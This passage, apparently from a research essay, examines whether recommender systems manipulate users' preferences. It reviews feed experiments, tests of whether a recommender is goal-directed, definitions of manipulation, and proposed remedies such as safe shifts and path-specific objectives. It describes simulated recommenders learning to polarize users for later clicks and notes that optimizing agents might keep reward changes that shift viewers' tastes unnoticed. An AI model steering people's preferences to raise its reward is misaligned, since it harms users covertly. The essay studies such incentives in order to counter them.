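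Facebook's internal reports, discussed earlier, suggest that political parties and publishers adapted in this way after the 2018 change in ranking. The Bluesky experiment found no change in what participants posted, but this is weak evidence against Clementson. The researchers changed what participants read, not how far their posts travelled, so participants had no new reason to post outrage. Most of them were also probably not politicians or professional creators, who have more to gain from studying what spreads.

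To measure changes in supply, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community, or randomly vary which kinds of post get creators a larger audience, and then see what people post. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would respond. They could not test this because their browser extension changed the feeds of only a few thousand people.

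### Which claims are overstated?

Researchers who say that people overstate the effects of algorithms are often disputing a specific claim, such as that algorithms are the primary cause of exposure to false and extremist content. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* responds to journalists and commentators who make this claim. It argues that what people choose to watch matters more, and cites a study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to extremist channels.

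A 2024 audit of YouTube supports this. Brown (2024) quotes one of its co-authors in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* as saying that people who just followed the recommendations would probably see less radical content than they do when they choose for themselves. The claim that YouTube's recommendations are the main way people end up watching extremists can therefore fairly be called "overstated". Both findings are about exposure, not about how radical videos affect the people who watch them. An average of 0.4% could also mean a few extremist recommendations for everyone or a great many for a small group.

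The evidence on false beliefs is similar. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But Garrett studied how much people used these platforms, not how the platforms ranked posts, so the study doesn't distinguish people with algorithmic feeds from people with chronological ones.

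X's algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarization in seven weeks, and the experiments that deliberately changed what people saw moved feelings by a point or two out of 100. These results do not show that feed algorithms are the main reason Americans dislike the other party. Effects that build up over many years, or that come from changes in what people post, could be larger, but these experiments could not measure them.

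Still, feeds can affect what people think. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed opinions about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities within seven weeks, and that switching it off did not reverse people's views. The shifts were modest, at roughly five to seven percentage points, and may be specific to X in 2023. But a platform can switch on an algorithm for millions of people at once.

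Hardly anyone has tested whether feeds change what people want to see. None of these researchers gave both groups the same varied feed afterwards and checked whether they chose different posts. The X users who began following conservative activists come closest to showing such a change. But Freitas-Groff's point about YouTube channels applies to them too. They may have already liked that sort of account and only discovered these ones through the algorithm.

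## Is a recommender a goal-directed agent or a ranking function?

A feed can change people's opinions without having that as a goal. Whether a recommender has goals depends on the test we use and on what we count as the recommender. The recommender could be the fixed scoring model that ranks posts at a given moment, that model together with the process that retrains it on new clicks, or the whole company, whose engineers set the weights and run the A/B tests. People who disagree about whether "the algorithm" is an agent are sometimes using the term for different systems.

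### Does a goal predict what it shows?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced the intentional stance, argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. A person playing against a chess program, for example, does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its code. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), this view implies, roughly, that whether a system is an agent always depends on an observer. On this view, we can only say how well the idea of an agent fits the system.

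MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. They start with a possible goal and work out how a system with that goal would act at every level of competence, from random to perfect. They then take the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

score = average of [log probability of the action, given the goal − log probability of the action, if chosen at random]

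In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The assumption that it wants cheese predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

We can score a feed in the same way. Take the earlier example in which one partisan post in 500 permanently raises a user's chance of clicking partisan posts from 0.30 to 0.60. Suppose Ana clicks hobby posts with probability 0.32 and Ben with probability 0.28. A fixed model that ranks by the next click shows Ana hobby posts and Ben partisan ones.

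| Goal ascribed to the model | What a perfect pursuer of that goal would show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A click on the next post | Hobby posts to Ana, partisan posts to Ben | 0.69 |
| The most clicks over 100 posts | Partisan posts to both | 0.19 |
| Users who like partisan posts more | Partisan posts to both | 0 |

The goal of getting the next click predicts the model's choices perfectly. The goal of making users more partisan predicts them no better than a coin toss, because it gives no reason to treat Ana and Ben differently. The goal of getting the most clicks over 100 posts predicts them a little better than a coin toss. Partisan posts would gain about five clicks from Ben but less than one from Ana, so a system that pursued this goal imperfectly would be more likely to show hobby posts to Ana than to Ben.

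A fixed scoring model therefore passes Dennett's test for a modest goal, but the test is easy to pass. The price-comparison site mentioned earlier would get the maximum score for the goal of showing the cheapest flight first. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its goal is defined as doing exactly what it does. The score is informative only for goals that concern something beyond the system's own actions, such as clicks or users' tastes, and it can be misleadingly low if nobody tests for the right goal.

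### Would it act differently if its effects changed?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test, by which a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug would, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

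The result of the test can depend on whether we include the process that made the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is.

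Suppose an app update makes cycling videos freeze after two seconds. A fixed scoring model will keep predicting that cyclists want to watch them. Some models, like X's, take in a user's recent actions, so they may rank the videos lower once that user has abandoned several. But the rule that turns a history into a ranking has not changed, and it may work badly on histories unlike those in its training data. If the company retrains the model every day, the model will learn that people abandon cycling videos and rank them lower for everyone.

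The model combined with its retraining therefore passes the test, but only for effects that show up in its data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an "inaction zone", in which a system gathers too few responses to a kind of video to justify an update. The researchers think this happened with celebrity videos before the bedtime reminders.

Those reminders ended up keeping people awake, so the company and the retrained system can both pass the causal test while working towards different outcomes.

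A company passes the causal test more easily than its software does, because its staff can notice effects that the model has no data on. For example, in early 2021 Facebook trained models to recognize posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The company changed its policy because of the policy's effects, which is what the test requires.

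Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a proposal for stopping recommenders from steering opinions. Engineers would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues had argued that this removes the incentive to control how opinions change. Kenton and colleagues reply that it depends on how engineers built the model. If they built it from past clicks, a change in how posts affect people would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues say we can interpret this as the recommender influencing people in a goal-directed way.

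That interpretation seems too strong for a myopic recommender. Suppose some users have come to like partisan posts after seeing many of them, and a recommender trained only to predict the next click learns to show those users more partisan posts. If partisan posts stopped changing people, fewer users would come to like them, and the recommender would show fewer of them overall after retraining. It would have adapted to a change in how posts affect people, even though it had never chosen a post less likely to be clicked in order to change someone. So a system can pass the causal test by responding to changes in its users, without selecting posts to produce those changes.

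### Does it plan?

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah sets a higher standard. He wrote in a 2021 Alignment Forum discussion that the core feature of AI alignment is that the system acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it hasn't seen before, and that recommenders don't do this. A system that does is like a commuter who finds a bridge closed and works out a new route from a map, rather than one who drives the same way every day out of habit.

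A fixed scoring model calculates a score for each post, and the software sorts the posts by score. The model has nothing like a map to plan with. Training it for the long term changes what the score means but doesn't add a plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that YouTube's ranking model estimates the long-term value of putting videos in a certain order, using rewards based on what viewers do within a session. Such a model can learn that one video tends to lead to more watching without comparing possible sequences of videos for a new viewer.

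Retraining doesn't involve planning either, only repeated small adjustments that improve the model's results on recorded data. These adjustments can produce a strategy with several stages, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender first polarized users and then benefited from their polarization. But their recommender learned to estimate each action's value by trial and error, and had no model of its users that it could use to plan ahead.

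A company does plan, because its engineers think of changes, predict their effects and test them. Software now does some of this planning. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues use Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to the recommender, write the code and manage the tests. One agent runs every day and is activated every five minutes to suggest changes and check training results. One of its roles is to search viewing records for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and use them to write new reward functions. A second agent decides once a day which changes to test on real users and which tests to stop. Both agents read a journal of past experiments. YouTube has launched several of the resulting changes.

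Other companies have built similar systems. Meta (2026) describes an agent that runs the whole cycle of experiments on the company's ad-ranking models. *AgentX* (2026) reports that agents at Kuaishou turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561%. These agents come much closer than a ranking model to meeting Shah's standard, because they use the results of earlier experiments to propose changes that nobody has tried.

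But these agents plan experiments on a recommender, and nothing in these papers suggests that they plan how to change a user. YouTube's agents have instructions to improve a list of measures while keeping others within limits. If a new reward function raised those measures by changing viewers' tastes, the agents might keep it without anyone recognizing why it worked. Their ideas also seem fairly modest so far. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, finds that most of their improvements are engineering refinements and that higher-level ideas are rare. People also often make the final decisions. In the system described in *AutoLR* (2026), agents do the work up to live testing, but engineers decide which changes to test on users and which to launch.

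| | Do goals predict its behaviour? | Would it adapt if its effects changed? | Does it plan for new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring model | Yes, for immediate responses | Mostly no | No |
| Model with its retraining | Yes, for whatever earns reward | Yes, if the change reaches its data | No |
| Company with its engineers and tests | Roughly, though its staff may disagree | Yes | Yes, partly through AI agents |

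Two people can therefore both be right when one calls a feed just a ranking function and the other calls it an agent, if the first means the fixed model and the second means the model with its retraining. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a researcher includes. The table also doesn't show whether any of the three has the particular goal of changing users.

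### Finding patterns without understanding people

Narayanan thinks social media algorithms mostly look for patterns in behaviour, with very little human knowledge about what makes a good recommendation built into them. People easily suppose that the algorithms are programmed with insights about what hooks users, because the companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan, this expertise goes mostly into the design of the apps.

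Narayanan gives the example of advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates for advertisements are so low that if even 0.1% of viewers click out of morbid curiosity, the software counts the advertisement as a success. It has no information about how many others were revolted. The advertisements may therefore look like a deliberate attempt to disgust people even if nobody intended that.

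The predictions are also poor for any one post. Engagement rates are under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, which Narayanan attributes to people being hard to predict. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that a recommender knows its users better than they know themselves.

This is a good argument against the all-seeing algorithm that some users describe, but a weaker one against Russell, whose argument does not require the software to understand people. "Simple" describes the code, but what the code learns depends on the objective and the data. The ranking software learned that earwax gets clicks without being programmed with a theory of disgust. If posts that make people angrier also got more clicks over the period that counts towards the reward, software could learn that the same way.

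The claim that little psychology goes into the algorithms may also be going out of date. Wang and colleagues at YouTube write that modern reward functions have to encode "nuanced psychological concepts" such as a user's intent and willingness to explore. A language model that writes reward functions can use information about human behaviour from its training data, although the ranking model still receives only a number.

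A recommender with low accuracy can still have a large effect on what people see. Suppose a woman engages with 0.8% of political posts and 0.6% of other posts, and there are plenty of both. A feed ranked purely by accurate predictions of engagement would show her nothing but politics, and she would ignore more than 99% of it. If a million people like her each saw 100 posts a day, the political feed would get 200,000 more engagements a day than one without politics. Narayanan largely agrees, writing that recommendation algorithms are accurate in the aggregate, which is where they are most powerful and sometimes dangerous. The example shows that a recommender can strongly favor posts people already respond to, but not that it selects posts for their effect on people's tastes.

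### Are the arguments for alarm weak?

Shah also criticizes widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders, partly because many of the problems they describe seem to predate recommenders. A podcast host pointed out to the technology critic Tristan Harris that WhatsApp has had bad outcomes without a recommender. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, but Shah thought this did not support the case against recommenders. Harris also treated changes at technology companies as proof that the critics had been right. Shah was not persuaded, since companies might change simply because of public outcry.

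A commenter replied that companies' incentive to spend billions on reinforcement-learning agents that keep people on their platforms was an obvious reason for concern. Shah accepted this as a reason to consider the possibility, but not to conclude that there was probably a real problem, and added that the data so far seemed unfavorable to the hypothesis.

This is a fair response to an argument based only on incentives. As the simulations showed, an objective can reward changing people even if a simpler policy does about as well. The comparison with WhatsApp is less persuasive, because it shows that people can spread harmful messages without a recommender, but not whether a recommender would make things worse. The data have also become more mixed since 2021, as Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's feed changed some political opinions. Shah did not claim to know that recommenders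 were harmless, and said their view was based on anecdotes and armchair speculation.

Shah's point about planning is a good reason not to treat today's feeds as small versions of an AI that schemes to control people. It is less relevant to whether feeds do harm, since a system can change its users without planning to. Shah draws a similar distinction between recommenders that polarize people as a side effect of seeking engagement and tools built specifically to persuade.

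### Would training choose the same posts anyway?

In the 2021 forum discussion of Russell's argument, one participant thought it did not matter whether a model radicalized people "intentionally", because training will pick a model that changes users if changing them is a good way to score well. Another suggested dropping the word and asking why training picks that model. Would training still pick a model that showed as much extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable? This participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

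*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formally defines intention in a similar way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once some other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

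Ward and colleagues also define a version that researchers can test from behaviour alone. They apply it to an agent trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though training had rewarded the agent for getting it.

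We can remove the effect of partisan posts on users' tastes and see whether the recommender's best choice changes. Suppose one partisan post in ten permanently raises a user's chance of clicking partisan posts to 0.60, and the recommender maximizes total clicks over ten posts. Ten hobby posts get 3.2 clicks on average.

| Chance of clicking a partisan post at first | Partisan clicks if tastes can change | Partisan clicks if tastes are fixed | Best choice when tastes are fixed |
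|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.05 | 3.0 | Hobby posts |
| 0.35 | 4.37 | 3.5 | Partisan posts |

When tastes can change, the recommender shows partisan posts in both rows. In the first row it does so only because those posts change the user, so it switches to hobby posts when we remove that effect. In the second row it shows partisan posts either way, so the answer to the forum participant's question is yes.

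If the answer is yes, that undermines the claim that the system shows extreme posts in order to change people, because the posts' immediate appeal is enough to explain the choice. The posts may still affect users, and the objective may still reward changing them. In the second row, for example, partisan posts still change people, and the change is worth almost one extra click.

But a yes doesn't prove that the system ignores its effects on users. Both rows describe the same long-horizon recommender, which takes later clicks into account. In the second row, either of two reasons would be enough for it to show partisan posts, so removing one makes no difference. To test whether it responds to the other, we would also have to make partisan posts less appealing.

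### Running the test

In a simulation, researchers could use Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison between two copies of a recommender, one trained on users whose tastes can change and the other on users whose tastes are fixed. They should compare what the two copies show to users with identical current tastes. If they only counted partisan posts, they might find more in the copy whose users can change simply because more of those users have come to like such posts, a difference that even a myopic recommender would produce.

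The researchers could also gradually lower the initial appeal of partisan posts and record when each copy stops showing them. In the example above, a recommender that maximized clicks over ten posts would show partisan posts to users whose initial chance of clicking them was as low as 0.17, or 0.32 if tastes could not change. A myopic recommender would stop at 0.32 in either case. The gap between the two thresholds measures how much immediate engagement the recommender will give up to change a user's tastes.

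A real platform cannot stop its users' tastes from changing, but its engineers could remove the link between recommendations and later behaviour from the training data. They could train one copy of a long-horizon model on data that pairs each recommendation with the later behaviour of a different, similar user, chosen without regard to what that user was shown. The data would contain about as much later engagement as before, but that engagement would no longer depend on the recommendation. If this copy ranked extreme posts as highly as a copy trained on the original data, the posts' later effects could not explain the ranking.

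Even if the copies differed, a change in tastes might not be the cause. A post can lead to more clicks by introducing someone to a channel they would always have liked, or by keeping them in the app longer. The engineers would need a separate measure of taste, such as what people choose when everyone gets the same varied feed.

This method would not work on a model trained only to predict the next click, because its training data give a recommendation no credit for later behaviour. For such a model, engineers would instead need to test whether the company's A/B tests favour versions that change people. They could rerun a long test with the daily reassignment of users described earlier and see whether the same version won. A different winner would not prove that tastes had changed, because reassignment removes the benefit of every lasting effect on users.

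Outside researchers can do little of this on a live platform. MacDermott and colleagues mention that their measure could be applied to a recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences, but calculating it requires running different policies in the system's environment, and records of what a feed has shown are not enough. So far they have tried the measure only on a simulated grid of 40 squares.

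## When is a change of preference manipulation, and can a recommender avoid causing it?

Every recommender affects its users, even one that picks posts at random. A feed might play a woman a few jazz tracks a week until she loves jazz and buys a saxophone. It could also show a man political insults until he opens the app forty times a day, mostly to get angry at strangers. Most people would object to the second change but not the first, yet it is hard to write a rule that separates them.

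### Four criteria and two users

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The objective could reward influence in both cases, since the woman may listen for longer once she loves jazz, and the man opens the app more often once he is hooked. This incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It is also not necessary, because a system with random settings could behave as manipulatively as possible by chance, although this is very unlikely.

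Some researchers count a system as intending to influence people if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. A fixed ranking model does not plan, so by this definition it does not intend to influence people.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence and agree to it are being persuaded, while people who know and do not agree are being coerced. If the woman asked for more jazz, she was persuaded. But it is unclear how much she has to know. She may know that software picks the tracks but not what engineers trained it to maximize.

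The man is harder to classify. Suppose he understands that replying to insults brings him more of them, and wishes he could stop. This would not be manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, because nothing is hidden from him. Coercion does not fit either if it means leaving someone only one acceptable choice, because he could close the app. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, take the view that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. That view fits him better.

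By one common definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The woman is probably no worse off for loving jazz, but the man probably is if he is losing sleep and friends. Harm is the only one of the four criteria that clearly separates the two cases, but people will also argue about it most. If the man's anger led him to campaign against a real injustice, for example, his allies might say the feed had done him good.

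Some researchers avoid this argument by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. That definition would rule out software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn faster, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, requires a manipulator to act intentionally and to exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. A recommender could exploit the sunk cost fallacy, for example, by leading people into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. If the recommender has no intentions, this is not manipulation under that definition, however effective it is.

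On Baron's less demanding account, a manipulator needs only to pursue some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Dropping intent altogether would make the definition too broad. A recommender that shows random posts to gather data might do covert harm once by accident, and few people would call that manipulation.

Baron's account suits feeds well because a company can count as manipulative under it even if its software has no intentions. Facebook's managers, for example, largely kept a formula that favoured comments after their own researchers had warned that it encouraged outrageous posts. Whether this was reckless is arguable, because the company made some changes and the research was about what people posted and saw, not about lasting changes in what they wanted. Nobody can question a ranking model about its motives, but memos and decisions can at least establish what managers knew.

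The man in the example is no better off if his compulsion was an unintended side effect. Any remedy that removes only the intent, or only the incentive, could therefore leave him with the same compulsion.

### Staying close to "safe shifts"

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues do not try to say which changes of taste are bad. They list a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalize a recommender for moving people away from them. They measure the departure like this:

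distance = sum over all steps of the average of [engagement with the chosen post, judged by the user's actual tastes − engagement with the same post, judged by the "safe" tastes]

In their circle simulation, engagement is the cosine of the angle between a user's taste and the chosen post. Suppose a user's taste starts at 130 degrees, a recommender moves it to 250, and the user picks a post at 250. The post scores 1 by the user's present taste and −0.5 by the original taste, so this step adds 1.5 to the distance. If the recommender had moved the taste only to 140 degrees and the user had picked a post there, the step would have added about 0.015.

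The researchers use two kinds of safe tastes, the ones people start with and the ones they would have developed anyway (a "natural shift"). Ideally, the natural shift would describe someone who could see everything available and fully control how their own preferences developed. Since no such person exists, the researchers use the tastes that simulated users develop when a recommender shows them random posts.

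The penalized recommenders maximize the sum of three equally weighted terms: ordinary engagement, the score the chosen posts would get by users' initial tastes, and the score they would get by users' natural tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
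| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalized recommenders have the highest totals, as expected, because their engineers trained them to increase that total. The more informative result is that, with reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced ordinary engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, but companies that celebrate gains of a fraction of 1% would find it hard to accept. The posts also suited the tastes people had started with (6.21) better than the tastes they now had (5.28).

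A real company would have to estimate its users' tastes. Estimates of the simulated users' tastes still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but they overstated the unpenalized one's total, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

The main difficulty is that there is no neutral baseline. If a site is full of political attacks, a random selection of its posts will be mostly political attacks, so a drift towards politics would count as natural. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" should mean random posts, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Even newest-first is not neutral for someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years, because the algorithm has already influenced which accounts that person follows, as the experiment on X suggested. The woman who discovered jazz might never have found it through random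 tracks, in which case the recommender would be penalized for introducing her to it.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave people's tastes free to move but stop the recommender from profiting when they do. They call something "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one example. The recommender then scores each possible action in this way:

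score = total reward expected after the action, if the delicate part had developed as it would have after a default action

In the first row of the previous section's example, a long-horizon recommender chose partisan posts over hobby posts only because the partisan posts changed the user's taste. If the designers calculate the reward as if the user's taste never changed, the recommender chooses hobby posts.

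A system trained with this method can still respond to changes it did not cause. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent trained on the new objective takes the long way round and gets 1, but it uses the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. A recommender trained this way would likewise show partisan posts to people who had come to like them on their own.

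To calculate the score, designers must decide how tastes would have developed by default. They can simulate a recommender they trust, apply a rule about how tastes usually change, or assume that tastes stay fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty to the site. All three methods slowed the drift in interests, had little effect on accuracy or loyalty, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, looked better at first but allowed more drift in the end.

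None of the methods stopped the drift. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. The click example has the same problem if partisan posts are more appealing than hobby posts from the start, because the recommender then chooses them even with tastes held fixed. If each partisan post has a 10% chance of changing a user, ten of them will change about 65% of users, even though the recommender was not rewarded for changing anyone.

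Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability. Designers also need a simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot identify the score for effects that take more than one step, however many users take part.

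The method removes what Farquhar and colleagues call the intent to use people's tastes as a means to an end. It would suit someone who objects to manipulation because of the manipulator's intentions, but it does much less for someone who objects because of the harm.

### Keeping tastes where they are

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make an unchanged user the goal. Their model represents each taste and each item as an arrow of length 1, and a user's rating of an item is again the cosine of the angle between them. After each recommendation, the taste moves:

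new taste = the direction of [old taste + step size × rating × item]

People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, which makes high ratings very easy to get. For example, a user rates an item 0.5 if it is 60 degrees from their taste. With a step size of 0.1, a recommender that shows only this item raises the rating to 0.83 after ten showings and to more than 0.99 after 30. It has learned almost nothing about the user except that they did not dislike the item.

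Dean and Morgenstern propose a different reward, the match between a user's current taste and their initial taste. Always showing the item closest to the initial taste doesn't preserve it. If that item is 20 degrees away, the user's taste moves until it matches the item and stays there. They instead choose at random among items on different sides of the user's taste, with probabilities that make the items' pulls on it cancel out. With one item 10 degrees to the left and another 30 degrees to the right, the recommender should show the nearer one about 72% of the time and the other 28%.

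Dean and Morgenstern prove that this keeps tastes close to where they started, provided that the available items surround the user's taste suitably and that people become less impressionable over time. If people stay equally impressionable, their tastes keep fluctuating. The recommender also has to know the initial taste, which is difficult because each recommendation that might reveal it also changes it. They show that a recommender can in principle work out the initial taste from ratings, but they leave a practical method, especially one that copes with noisy ratings, to later work.

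Success would also create a problem, because people often have good reasons to change. A 14-year-old who joins a video site should not have the same tastes at 24. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that a related objective, which scores every recommendation by a person's initial preferences, can keep people from moving on from those preferences. If Bob likes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences but later loses interest, the best policy under this objective is to get him interested again.

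The same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should keep encouraging him.

### Asking people what they want to want

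Ashton and Franklin object that all such methods ignore whether the user welcomes the change. They propose asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they did not. Ashton and Franklin also report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help, while keeping it fixed would be a hindrance.

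In one proposed procedure, a recommender would predict how an item might change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn people about what they are going to see. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it infers a new passion for 1970s musicals from someone's history and they say this is wrong, it could treat those clicks as an anomaly.

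Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which Meta asks people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and takes the answer into account. A platform could also ask afterwards whether people approve of how they have changed. Asking only afterwards would be risky, because the change may be the reason they approve. The man with the outrage habit may now believe that anyone who is not furious is not paying attention. If the thought of becoming like this would have appalled him a year earlier, his two answers together are a better warning than either alone. The jazz lover would probably approve of the change both before and after it.

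Consent has limits as well. Nobody can yet reliably predict how a post will affect a particular person, so a request for consent often couldn't describe the change accurately. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a system could learn to change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. A company that earns money from the time people spend on its platform also has a reason not to ask how much time they want to spend there.

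There is some evidence from real people that serving considered preferences is practical. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people that compared recommenders targeting people's actual preferences with recommenders targeting the preferences they would ideally have. Targeting ideal preferences led to somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more. The experiment did not test whether either kind of recommender changed what people wanted.

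### Limiting how far tastes can move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want and propose a limit on how much. At each moment, they measure the gap between the tastes a user would be expected to have under the recommender and under some baseline. The recommender is acceptable only if

sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ total budget, and the gap at each moment ≤ a fixed cap

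The cap is supposed to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. A cap of 5 units allows a 5-unit jump overnight as well as a 5-unit drift over a year. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one moment to the next.

A lasting change also uses some of the budget at every step, which can produce odd results. Suppose the woman's taste moves 5 units towards jazz in the first week and stays there. If the change is measured weekly, it uses 260 units in a year. A man whose tastes swing by 50 units for five weeks and then return to normal uses only 250. The cap could rule out his swing, but the budget alone would treat her new taste for jazz as slightly worse.

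The formula can also miss polarization because it compares expected tastes. If the designers represent political taste as a number, and a recommender is equally likely to push a user far left or far right, the average does not move and the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran say designers could compare whole probability distributions instead, which might detect this.

They present the formulas as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the baseline and the limits open. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. A strict limit on influence would stop a feed from making the man's habit much worse, but would also stop the feed from helping him much to break it.

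Carroll and colleagues found a more general version of this problem in 2024, when they compared eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either left room for undesirable influence or risked being too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, only doing nothing passes. The jazz lover might lose out as well, because her earlier preferences could rule out a policy that included a few saxophone solos she found tedious at the time.

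### From simulations to live platforms

None of the papers that propose these remedies reports a trial on a live platform. Carroll and colleagues tested safe shifts on simulated users, and Farquhar and colleagues did the same with path-specific objectives. Dean and Morgenstern offer proofs, and the proposals on meta-preferences and bounded influence have not been tested even in simulation. YouTube and Meta use loosely related surveys in ranking, which ask users whether something was worth watching or reading, but not whether they like how the feed is changing their tastes.

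European law gives users a cruder remedy. According to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, a newsletter article, the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling, and a Dutch court has ordered Meta to make that option easy to find and to stop switching people back. These rules let people leave a feed they think is changing them, but do not require the company to measure whether it is.
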